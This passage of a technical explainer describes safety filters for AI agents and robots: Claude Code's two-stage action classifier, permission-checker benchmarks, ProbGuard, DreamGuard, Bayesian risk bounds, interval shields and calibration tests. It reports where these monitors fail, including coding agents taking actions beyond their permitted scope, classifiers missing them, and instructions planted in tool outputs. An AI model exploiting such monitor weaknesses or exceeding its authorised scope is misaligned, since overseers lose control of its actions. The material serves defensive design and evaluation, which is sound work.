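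Fixed weights suit offensive words better than commands. "Backup" has the same weight in "restore the backup" as in "delete the backup", although only the second is dangerous. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity doesn't fully break down into separate words. Their calculation is also exact only for the hidden Markov model, which approximates the language model.

A method that needs less computation scores only a short list of partial texts. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) trains a model to associate unsafe content with a special tag. During generation, the program checks how likely the tag is to come next in each partial text, drops the half where it is most likely, and continues with the most probable of the rest. It always drops half, however many of the texts are unsafe, so it can discard harmless texts or keep dangerous ones.

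### Scoring a proposed tool call

Waiting until the agent has written a complete command makes its meaning much clearer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter of this kind for a coding agent, a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands for a user. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without a check. A second language model, the classifier, examines most other actions in two stages:

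1. It answers with a single token, block or allow, under instructions to block when in doubt.
2. If the answer is block, it examines the action again and reasons step by step before deciding.

Most actions pass the first stage, so the program rarely runs the longer reasoning. The two stages also share almost all of their input, so the second can reuse most of the first's computation.

The classifier's input contains the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations, which might mislead the classifier into a bad decision, and the output of tools, where an attacker could have planted instructions.

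| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but roughly triples the false passes. The 17 per cent false-pass rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

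When the filter blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and proposes another action. In effect, the filter draws candidates one at a time. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the filter hands the decision to the user.

The user may not be a better judge than the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

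### When the request leaves out the rule

An independent test produced much higher error rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, many with deliberately vague instructions. For example, an agent might be told to delete old files but not that it may delete only the user's own. Claude Code's checker approved 54 per cent of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope and blocked 37 per cent of the permitted actions. The corresponding figures were 80 and 31 per cent for Qwen Code, and 93 and 10 per cent for Codex.

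Replacing the classifiers with stronger models did not solve the problem. With Codex, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. With Claude Code, they fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and the program treats a refusal as a block.

For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the request nor any tool output contained the rule that forbade them. A warehouse shield starts with a list of unsafe states, whereas these checkers had to guess what counted as unsafe. The researchers added a sentence stating which files, jobs or services the agent could change, then reran the checkers on the same actions. Miss rates fell from 67–92 per cent to 8–26 per cent, and false alarms fell to 2 or 3 per cent. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed a forbidden action.

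These sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real user's instructions may not be. Some errors also remained because the checkers lacked information about the target. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier command. When Yang and colleagues ran the same test procedure with several models, adding tool outputs reduced misses on job cancellations from 60 to 4 per cent once the rule was stated explicitly. Leaving out tool outputs, as Claude Code does, protects the classifier from planted instructions but makes such cases harder to judge.

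### Scoring the state of the task

Some dangers build up over several steps that look harmless individually. A household robot may turn on the stove and then go to the front door to collect a parcel. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, present a monitor that estimates how likely an agent is to remain safe from its current state. It works as follows:

1. The designer chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long.
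2. A program translates records of earlier runs into these facts. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, so *n* facts give at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> states.
3. The program counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state and turns the counts into probabilities.
4. A model checker calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state.
5. During operation, the monitor intervenes if this probability is below a threshold *θ*.

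If the agent moved from state *i* to state *j* in *n<sub>ij</sub>* of its *n<sub>i</sub>* moves from *i*, and *k<sub>i</sub>* next states are possible, the estimated probability in step 3 is

*P*(*j* | *i*) = (*n<sub>ij</sub>* + 1) / (*n<sub>i</sub>* + *k<sub>i</sub>*).

Adding 1 keeps the model from assigning zero probability to an event that has not happened yet. If there are three possible next states and the agent never reached the unsafe one in 30 moves, the formula still gives that state a probability of 1/33, or about 3 per cent.

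The result is a Markov chain, which is an MDP without a choice of actions. Its probabilities include the agent's usual choices, so the risk is calculated as if the agent will keep behaving as it did in the records. A designer who replaces the agent's language model would need new records.

Suppose a robot is in the kitchen with the stove on. It turns the stove off with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves. Once away, it returns in time with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays away too long. If *r<sub>K</sub>* is the risk in the kitchen and *r<sub>A</sub>* the risk while away, then

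*r<sub>K</sub>* = 0.2 × *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>A</sub>* = 0.4 + 0.6 × *r<sub>K</sub>*.

The solution is *r<sub>K</sub>* ≈ 0.09 and *r<sub>A</sub>* ≈ 0.45, so the probability of staying safe is 0.91 while the robot is in the kitchen and 0.55 after it leaves. With *θ* = 0.9, the monitor intervenes only after the robot has left. Before then, the score is 0.91 whether the robot is about to turn off the stove or walk out. ProbGuard scores the current state rather than each possible action, so it can detect a dangerous state but cannot identify which action to block.

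### ProbGuard's results and cost

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated household agent that used the language model GPT-4o-mini. They learned each Markov chain from 30 recorded runs. When the monitor intervened, it either stopped the task or added a warning to the agent's instructions and let the agent reconsider.

| Response | Threshold *θ* | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
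| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented 94 per cent of the unsafe runs but reduced completed tasks by 82 per cent, so much of its safety came from stopping nearly everything. Warnings gave a better balance: they reduced unsafe runs by about two-thirds and kept four-fifths of the completed tasks. Warnings work only if the language model responds sensibly, because a warning does not block the action.

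The researchers also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. The monitor predicted the violation in all seven test scenarios. With *θ* = 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. With *θ* = 0.7 the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but the false-alarm rate was 100 per cent, so warnings at that setting do not distinguish dangerous drives from safe ones.

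Calculating the probability from scratch took 430 milliseconds for each of the household agent's decisions. Since the Markov chain does not change during operation, the program can calculate the value for each state in advance and look it up, as a robot's shield does. This reduced the overhead to under 50 milliseconds with up to 32 states. In the driving tests, the overhead was about 100 milliseconds. The number of commands the agent can write does not affect these times.

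The guarantee needs far more data than the experiments used. Wang and colleagues calculate that keeping the error to at most ten percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household models, and between 185 and 1,016 for the driving models. Even then, the guarantee covers only errors in the estimated probabilities, and more runs will not reveal an important fact that the designer left out.

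### Predicting the state after the action

A filter can combine the two approaches by predicting the state that a proposed action would lead to and scoring that state. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small neural network that keeps a fixed-size summary of the task so far. For each proposed action, the network predicts the next summary and uses it to estimate two scores: whether the action itself is harmful, and whether the task is heading towards harm. For example, an agent might find a confidential file, copy it to a shared folder and later create a public link to the folder. The second score can rise before the agent proposes the link.

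On new examples from the benchmark used for training, DreamGuard flagged 96.3 per cent of the unsafe runs and 3.7 per cent of the safe ones. All the percentages for this test are multiples of 1/27, so the test probably included only about 27 runs of each kind. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, DreamGuard flagged 74 to 77 per cent of unsafe runs and 10 to 29 per cent of safe ones.

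Each check took about 25 milliseconds on average, while two filters that reason with a large language model took between 5 and 19 seconds. When Lin and colleagues removed the step that predicts the next state in one of the benchmarks, false alarms rose from 9.8 to 25.4 per cent, and the filter caught slightly fewer unsafe runs.

### Bounding the risk when the model may be wrong

All these filters can be wrong with high confidence if their model of the world is wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes considering many possible models, called theories, and blocking an action if any plausible theory predicts too much risk.

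Each theory starts with a prior probability. As data come in, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well and lowers that of the others. The updated value is the posterior probability. Suppose the robot at Start is considering the yard and has three theories about it:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Risk of the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no traffic | 0.90 | 0.05 |
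| Some traffic | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Heavy traffic | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The average risk, weighted by the posterior probabilities, is 0.073. A threshold of 0.10 would allow the yard, even though the true risk is 0.60 if the third theory is right.

Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability. They keep a theory if its probability is at least *α* times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is then

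true risk ≤ highest risk predicted by any theory that remains.

This bound holds at every step and for every action with probability at least 1 − *δ* if *α* is smaller than *δ* times the prior probability of the true theory. If the three theories began with equal priors, 95 per cent confidence requires *α* to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. With *α* = 0.01, all three theories remain, so the bound is 0.60 and the filter blocks the yard. Raising *α* to 0.05 removes the third theory and lowers the bound to 0.20, but the guaranteed confidence falls below 85 per cent.

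A simpler version, for independent observations from a fixed source, uses the single theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted risk. Here that is the first theory, which predicts a risk of 0.05. The proof shows that the chosen theory's predicted risk will be high enough once there is enough data, but it doesn't give the amount needed. An agent's observations usually aren't independent draws from a fixed source, because they depend on its earlier actions.

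Both versions require the true theory to be among those considered, with a prior above zero. This requirement is weaker than that of Jansen and colleagues' shield, which needs the correct model from the start. The theories must also predict harm as an event that either happens or does not.

The researchers tested the idea on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards. A reward above a certain limit caused an explosion and ended the run. With 1,024 theories and equal priors, 95 per cent confidence requires *α* to be below about 0.00005. The filter rejected almost every action when *α* was very small, and so few when it was near 1 that explosions were common. At intermediate values, it performed much like a filter that used the average risk. Even a filter that knew the true risks allowed many explosions at a threshold of 0.10, because 25 actions at that risk have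 a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one.

For a language-model agent, a theory would have to describe the files, people and computer systems that the agent's commands affect. Calculating exact posterior probabilities for such theories is infeasible. The filter does not have to list every possible command, but it has to search for the most pessimistic plausible theory each time the agent proposes an action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate both the probabilities and the search. The proofs do not cover the networks' errors, and correcting for them remains an open problem, especially if the agent learns to find actions whose risk the networks underestimate.

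## Testing the filter and finding its errors

A shield can do every calculation correctly and still allow dangerous actions if its model of the world is wrong. A learned risk predictor has no explicit model to inspect, and its errors depend on its training data. Designers therefore have to look for errors in the shield's model and in the predictor's training data.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose the designer of the robot at Start watched 50 slow drives through the corridor, saw one crash, and entered a risk of 0.02 for going slowly, when the true risk is 0.08. This mistake is easy to make, because a true risk of 0.08 still gives about an 8 per cent chance of seeing at most one crash in 50 drives.

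| Action at Start | Risk in the shield's table | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| corridor, then slow | 0.0298 | 0.0892 |
| yard | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| jump | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the shield allows the corridor even though almost 9 per cent of these runs end in a crash. An additive margin of 0.01 does more harm, because it blocks the yard, which is now the safest route. A fallback to the safest action would also choose the corridor.

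The shield's own output gives no sign of the error. The figures agree with each other, at least one action always passes, and the shield never uses the fallback. The error shows only in the number of crashes, which is about 89 in 1,000 runs through the corridor instead of 30. An operator who counts crashes separately for each action finds the cause sooner, because 100 slow drives lead to about eight crashes instead of two. If the risk were 0.02, eight or more crashes would occur in only about one in a thousand such tests.

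### Ranges instead of single numbers

An interval model gives each probability a range that reflects how much data the designer has. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build one from a fixed set of recorded runs. Around each estimated probability they place a margin from Hoeffding's inequality,

*η* = √(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*N*)),

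where *N* is the number of times the agent took that action in that state, and *δ* is the acceptable chance that the range misses the truth. For 50 drives and *δ* = 0.05, the margin is 0.19, so the risk of going slowly could be anything from 0 to 0.21.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated from the exact distribution of the number of crashes. This interval is much narrower when crashes are rare. For one crash in 50 drives, it runs from 0.0005 to 0.107, which still includes the true value of 0.08.

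A shield relies on all its ranges at once, so each one needs a much smaller *δ*. In a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions, 95 per cent confidence in the whole model requires *δ* = 0.05/1,000 for each transition. With 1,000 observations per action, this widens Hoeffding's margin from 0.043 to 0.073.

The shield then computes risks with the usual recursion, but at each step it also picks probabilities from the ranges. A pessimistic shield picks the ones that make the risk highest, and an optimistic shield picks the ones that make it lowest. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, an action's risk is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, so the pessimistic shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

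The next table applies both readings to the corridor, assuming for simplicity that the designer knows every other probability exactly.

| Reading | Risk of going slowly | Risk of the corridor at Start | With a threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.0005 | 0.0105 | allowed |
| Single estimate | 0.02 | 0.0298 | allowed |
| Pessimistic | 0.107 | 0.109 | blocked |
| True value | 0.08 | 0.0892 | – |

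The pessimistic shield correctly sends the robot through the yard. Inside the corridor, however, it rates going fast, which has a known risk of 0.10, as slightly safer than going slowly, whose risk might be 0.107. A pessimistic shield can therefore rank a bad option with a known risk above a better one that hasn't been tried often enough.

The optimistic shield corrects itself, but only after crashes. After 500 slow drives and 40 crashes, the range for a slow drive's crash probability is roughly 0.058 to 0.107. Even the optimistic estimate of the corridor's risk is then about 0.067, so the shield blocks the corridor. The pessimistic shield avoids those crashes but also prevents the drives that could show the corridor to be safe.

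### Results with interval shields

Galesloot and colleagues prove that, at the chosen confidence level, every action their shield allows has a true risk within the threshold, again assuming the safest later behaviour. They need to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four tasks and looked at the average and the ten worst runs. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In the largest task, a small version of PAC-MAN with about 118,000 states, the worst shielded runs scored better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. In a task where the agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice, a small dataset produced a policy that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

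Brorholt and colleagues' program learns the model during training, updating the ranges and rebuilding the shield every 1,000 episodes. By default, it uses a pessimistic shield with ranges that shrink faster than those from Hoeffding's inequality but have no formal guarantee.

Before its first update, this shield classifies every action as too dangerous and relies almost entirely on its fallback. This reliance ended after one or two updates in most tasks, but it lasted much longer in a collision-avoidance task where another aircraft moves at random. A high fallback rate is therefore a useful sign that a shield lacks data.

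In this aircraft task, pessimism also led to a less safe policy. The agent found a mediocre route early, the shield rated it as relatively safe because the agent had used it so often, and later updates kept the agent on it. To limit this problem, the agent ignores the shield and picks a random action in 5 per cent of its steps. In tests without these random actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five tasks. However, they mean the shield does not fully protect the agent during training, since an episode of 100 steps contains about five unprotected ones.

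In a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policy crashed in 99.2 per cent of episodes without a shield, 4.5 per cent with a shield given the true probabilities, and 4.0 per cent with one given the learned ranges. The rewards were 30.4, 19.9 and 8.3 respectively, so uncertainty about the model cut the reward by more than half compared with the shield given the true probabilities.

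Good probability estimates do not make up for a short horizon. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky but more rewarding one, then follows it for 100 steps.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes / reward | Gravity well: unsafe episodes / reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% / 9.6 | 47.1% / 24.6 |
| 50 | 40.1% / 9.6 | 13.2% / 19.4 |
| 75 | 40.1% / 9.6 | 6.9% / 13.6 |
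| 100 | 0% / 5.1 | 4.0% / 8.3 |
| 200 | 0% / 5.1 | 1.5% / 1.2 |

A designer who tested the crossroads shield only at 6, 50 and 75 steps would have concluded that the horizon made no difference.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine probability ranges with a risk budget for the whole run. The rule is the same as with exact probabilities, except that the agent's new budgets must fit within the current one even for the worst probabilities in the ranges. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent. Going slowly through the corridor has a worst-case total risk of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.107, or about 11.6 per cent, so the robot may do this in about 76 per cent of its runs if it takes the yard in the rest. Its true crash rate is then about 8 per cent, which is within the limit.

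Every policy accepted by the shield with ranges is proven to keep to the limit in the real environment, provided that the true probabilities lie within the ranges. Tests on three kinds of task compared this shield with one that used single estimates, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. The shield with single estimates earned high rewards but often missed the required level of safety when it had little or a moderate amount of data. The shield with ranges met the requirement and earned more as the data grew. With too little data, the program sometimes could not build the shield with ranges, because no policy was safe enough in the worst case.

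These tests alone would be weak evidence, because the researchers measured safety on only 15 episodes for each of three training runs. Even if none of those 45 episodes had a violation, the true failure rate could still be 6 per cent. The assurance comes from the proof, so it depends on the proof's assumptions.

An outcome that has never occurred in 100 trials could still have a probability as high as 3.6 per cent. Ruling it out requires assuming that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or knows a minimum probability that every possible transition exceeds.

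Ranges also cover only the error from limited data. Suppose the designer recorded 200 crashes in 10,000 slow drives on a dry floor, which gives a range of 1.7 to 2.3 per cent. If the floor is now wet and the risk has risen to 8 per cent, the range is still narrow but no longer contains the true risk. The operator therefore has to keep counting crashes after the shield goes into use.

### How learned predictors fail

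A predictor's score may not be a probability. *EigenSafe* (2025) points out that many learned safety critics produce values that rank situations by danger but do not give the probability of failure.

A predictor is calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often actions turn out to be unsafe, so that about 5 per cent of the actions it scores at 0.05 are unsafe. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) examines programs that predict from camera images whether a simulated vehicle will stay safe. Before correction, the programs were typically overconfident when they predicted safety, which is more dangerous than being underconfident. A correction fitted to held-out data reduced this error, even for long prediction horizons.

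Calibration, or how closely predicted risk matches actual risk, is separate from the ability to rank dangerous actions above safe ones. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* tests a collision predictor trained with and without an explicit penalty for miscalibration. The penalty reduced the average gap between predicted and actual risk from 0.14 to 0.04. It hardly changed the ranking score, which was 0.88 with the penalty and 0.87 without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A test of ranking alone would therefore have missed the difference in calibration.

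Unfamiliar situations cause a different error. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, note that filters built on world models may confidently rate a risky situation as safe if nothing like it was in the training data. Their filter treats high uncertainty itself as a danger and steers the robot away from it. *SEVI* (2026) presents a critic that estimates an action's risk and how reliable that estimate is, along with a recovery policy that can take over.

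Such filters depend on detecting when the predictor is unreliable. A common method is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. But Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, point out that the networks may all agree and be wrong. Their filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. When recent errors are large, it considers a wider set of possible states and acts on the most dangerous one. In simulations and on a real robot, this led to far fewer failures than earlier filters of this type. Because the filter reacts to past errors, it cannot warn of a hazard that appears without an earlier mismatch.

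Failures are also scarce in the data, and become scarcer as training succeeds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* describes how a critic that learns from recent experience can then forget what led to earlier accidents. The paper's remedy is to store safe and unsafe experience separately and keep training the critic on both. Scarcity also makes accuracy misleading. In the test data for the collision predictor, 11.4 per cent of the examples were collisions, so a program that always predicted "safe" would be right 88.6 per cent of the time.

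A critic also goes out of date when the policy changes. With the original figures for the corridor, a critic trained on slow drives still estimates the risk at 0.0298 after the robot starts driving fast, when the true risk is 0.109. Designers should therefore repeat the tests after every policy change, including an update to the model behind a language-model agent.

### Errors that selection picks out

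Suppose a predictor lets through 1 per cent of unsafe actions. If it checks 100 unsafe candidates and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63 per cent. The errors are often not independent. A predictor that misjudges jumps in general may pass nearly all unsafe jumps in some states and none in others. Failures are then less frequent, but drawing another candidate is less likely to avoid them.

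How often the agent acts unsafely also depends on how it chooses among the proposals that pass the filter. Suppose ten of the robot's 20 proposals are safe and always pass. The other ten are unsafe but save time, so their expected reward is higher. There is a 9.6 per cent chance that at least one unsafe proposal passes. If the robot picks at random from the proposals that pass, it takes an unsafe action in only 0.9 per cent of decisions, because the safe proposals outnumber the unsafe ones. If it picks the one with the highest expected reward, it takes an unsafe action whenever an unsafe proposal passes, which is in 9.6 per cent of decisions.

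A pass is also less trustworthy in a situation where few proposals are safe. If *u* is the share of proposals that are unsafe and *f* is the false-pass rate, and every safe proposal passes, the probability that a passing action is unsafe is

*uf* / (*uf* + 1 − *u*).

The next table uses a false-pass rate of 1 per cent.

| Unsafe share of proposals | Average number of draws until one passes | Chance that the passing action is unsafe |
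|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 90% | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 50 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91 | 91% |

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for language models that solve mathematical problems, where an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. When people examined the accepted answers, they found more wrong ones among problems that had needed more attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) considers code that passes its tests but contains subtle bugs. If such bugs carry a penalty, drawing more candidates helps only up to a point, and if the penalty is large enough, it is best to draw none.

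A filter should therefore stop after a limited number of rejections and use its fallback. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows how small this limit must be. With *N* candidates, the success rate differs from that of a checker with no false passes by at most *N* times the average false-pass rate. If that rate is 1 per cent, checking up to five candidates can lower the success rate by at most five percentage points, but with 100 candidates the bound reaches 100 points and rules nothing out. Checking the same candidate repeatedly helps little, because the repeated answers are not independent.

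Checking every action does not avoid this problem if the risks are estimates. Suppose 100,000 of the eight robots' 390,625 joint moves are unsafe in some state, and one in a thousand of those is wrongly estimated to be safe. About 100 unsafe moves would then be allowed, and a learner that seeks reward may well find them. Exact risks from a correct model avoid the problem. Upper bounds that all hold at once also avoid it, because choosing among valid bounds cannot make one of them invalid. This is a practical reason to accept the wider ranges these bounds require.

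### Checking the scores

To test calibration, the designer groups actions by predicted risk and compares the predictions for each group with the outcomes.

| Predicted risk | Actions tested | Average prediction | Actually unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 9,000 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 1–5% | 800 | 3% | 9% |
| Above 5% | 200 | 20% | 22% |

The average gap between predicted and actual risk, weighted by the number of actions, is only 0.6 percentage points. But if the threshold is 5 per cent, the group of actions just below it is three times as dangerous as predicted. The designer should check the groups near the threshold closely and put an error margin on each, as *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* does.

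Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, recommends testing predictions at the decisions where the agent uses them. Prasad studied game-playing agents that predict a range of possible scores for each action, which lets a user compare how risky two actions are. At states where the predictions implied a real difference in risk between the two leading actions, Prasad saved the game and played on 2,000 times after each action. For one type of agent in three games, the replays refuted 66 to 84 per cent of the strongest predicted differences and confirmed none. In a control game with known differences, the same test confirmed 97 per cent of cases. The test can also be used on safety critics, but these percentages do not carry over to them because the agents predicted scores, not accidents.

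Prasad also describes two mistakes that anyone using a simulator could make. The first attempt copied the game's random-number generator along with the game, so every replay had the same outcome and all risk seemed to vanish. The second attempt used only 200 replays, and random variation alone made two-thirds of the predicted differences appear confirmed.

A filter must be tested against a measure of risk that is independent of it. For their insulin controller, Liu and colleagues report that the predicted risk fell on the same side of the threshold as a risk calculated afterwards in 98.12 per cent of steps. The later calculation used the controller's own formula with the patient's actual next blood-sugar response. The agreement therefore shows that the network predicts the formula's result well, but not that the formula measures the danger to the patient. The predicted risk exceeded the threshold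 in 47.60 per cent of steps and the later figure in 49.27 per cent. Given the agreement rate, about 1.8 per cent of all steps were therefore false passes and only 0.1 per cent were false alarms.

This is why designers should report false passes and needless blocks separately:

- The false-pass rate is the share of unsafe actions that the filter allows.
- The needless-block rate is the share of safe actions that it blocks.

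To judge whether the filter was right to block an action, the designer has to know what would have happened if the action had been allowed. The operator never sees this in normal use, so the designer has to use a simulator or a separate set of examples. If the filter's risk score assumes the safest possible behaviour after the action, the simulated robot must behave that way too. Otherwise the test will count harm caused by the policy's later choices as the filter's error.

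The designer must choose the threshold on one set of examples and test it on another. In the study of the collision predictor, the researchers set the threshold to catch 90 per cent of the collisions in one set. On new examples, the best version missed 14 per cent of collisions instead of the expected 10.

### How many tests are enough

If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this probability to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. One failure in those trials raises the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

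This bound on the false-pass rate holds only if all 3,000 trials are unsafe actions. If one proposal in a hundred is unsafe, the designer needs about 300,000 ordinary proposals to find 3,000 unsafe ones. The trials must also resemble real use, because test drives on a dry floor reveal little about the false-pass rate on a wet floor.

Small failure rates add up over a run. With a 0.1 per cent chance of failure at each of 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 63 per cent. Keeping this probability below 1 per cent requires a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per step, and confirming that rate takes about 300,000 steps without a failure. Testing whole runs takes the same amount of work, since it takes 300 failure-free runs of 1,000 steps to bound the failure rate per run at 1 per cent.

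Whole runs are the better test because they include the effect of many small permitted risks, the fallback, and how the policy responds when the filter blocks its choice. The designer should record total violations per episode with the filter on and off, along with completed tasks and how often the fallback is used. The last two figures are needed because a robot that never moves would get the best result on violations alone.

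When a test or an accident reveals a false pass, the designer can at least prevent it from happening again. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a table that stores each disastrous combination of state and action and blocks it from then on. Several agents can share the table. A learned shield can recognise similar mistakes that nobody has made yet, but it may also allow an old one again, so Shperberg and colleagues suggest using both. The table works only if states recur exactly and someone can tell which action caused the disaster.

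### A learned ranking with a shield behind it

In the combined design of *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, the robot considers 16 short action sequences for each decision. A world model predicts each one's progress and risk, and the program ranks them. The shield then applies eight fixed checks, such as whether the robot's body would hit a known obstacle and whether the robot could still brake in time at the end of the sequence. The robot executes the highest-ranked sequence that passes. If none passes, it stops, then tries to back up, then looks for new sequences, and finally asks a person for help.

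The researchers tested the parts separately and together in a simulator, with 600 episodes for each version.

| Version | Tasks completed | Collisions | Robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's first proposal | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Random choice, with shield | 31% | 7% | 22% |
| Learned ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% |

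The shield accounts for most of the reduction in collisions. Adding the ranking to the shield raised the completion rate by seven percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. With 600 episodes, the difference between 4 and 3 per cent in collisions and the three-point gain in completed tasks over the ranking alone are both too small to mean much.

Collisions still happened with the shield on. The shield guarantees only that every executed action passes the eight checks, which does not rule out hitting a transparent obstacle or a person who steps in front of the robot afterwards. This guarantee holds however badly the predictor performs, because the predictor only changes the order of the actions and cannot bypass the shield.

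The shield took 14 milliseconds per decision on the robot's own computer, and the whole process took 590 milliseconds. The ranking therefore runs separately, and if it arrives too late, the robot uses only the policy and the shield.

Two filters in a row are most useful when they fail for different reasons. If one misses 14 per cent of dangerous actions and the other misses 10 per cent, only 1.4 per cent get past both, provided their errors are independent. If both rely on the same camera, both miss any danger that the camera does not capture.

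### Choosing a filter

A designer can choose between the main types of filter in this order:

1. **Severity of failure.** Set the highest acceptable failure rate for a whole run and calculate how many clean runs would confirm it. If that many tests are impossible, or a single failure would be a disaster, do not rely on a learned score alone. Give the final decision to a model-based shield or to fixed rules, with a ready-made fallback.
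2. **Quality of the model.** Check whether the possible outcomes are known and whether there are enough data for narrow ranges. If not, score the policy's candidates with a calibrated predictor, limit the number of redraws, and add fixed rules for actions that are plainly dangerous.
3. **Number of actions.** With a good model, estimate the size of the full risk table. If the computer can fill it in before the agent starts, use the full check, since looking up a risk then takes almost no time.
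4. **Time per decision.** If the table is too large, try a reduced check that covers only the dangerous places, gives each agent its own shield, or calculates risks on the way to the next decision. The last of these needs decisions that are far enough apart. Test the assumption behind each reduction, for example by sending two vehicles towards the robot from opposite ends of a corridor.
5. **Too many actions even for a reduced check.** Combine the methods. Let the policy propose a few actions, rank them with a predictor, and have the shield check them in that order until one passes.
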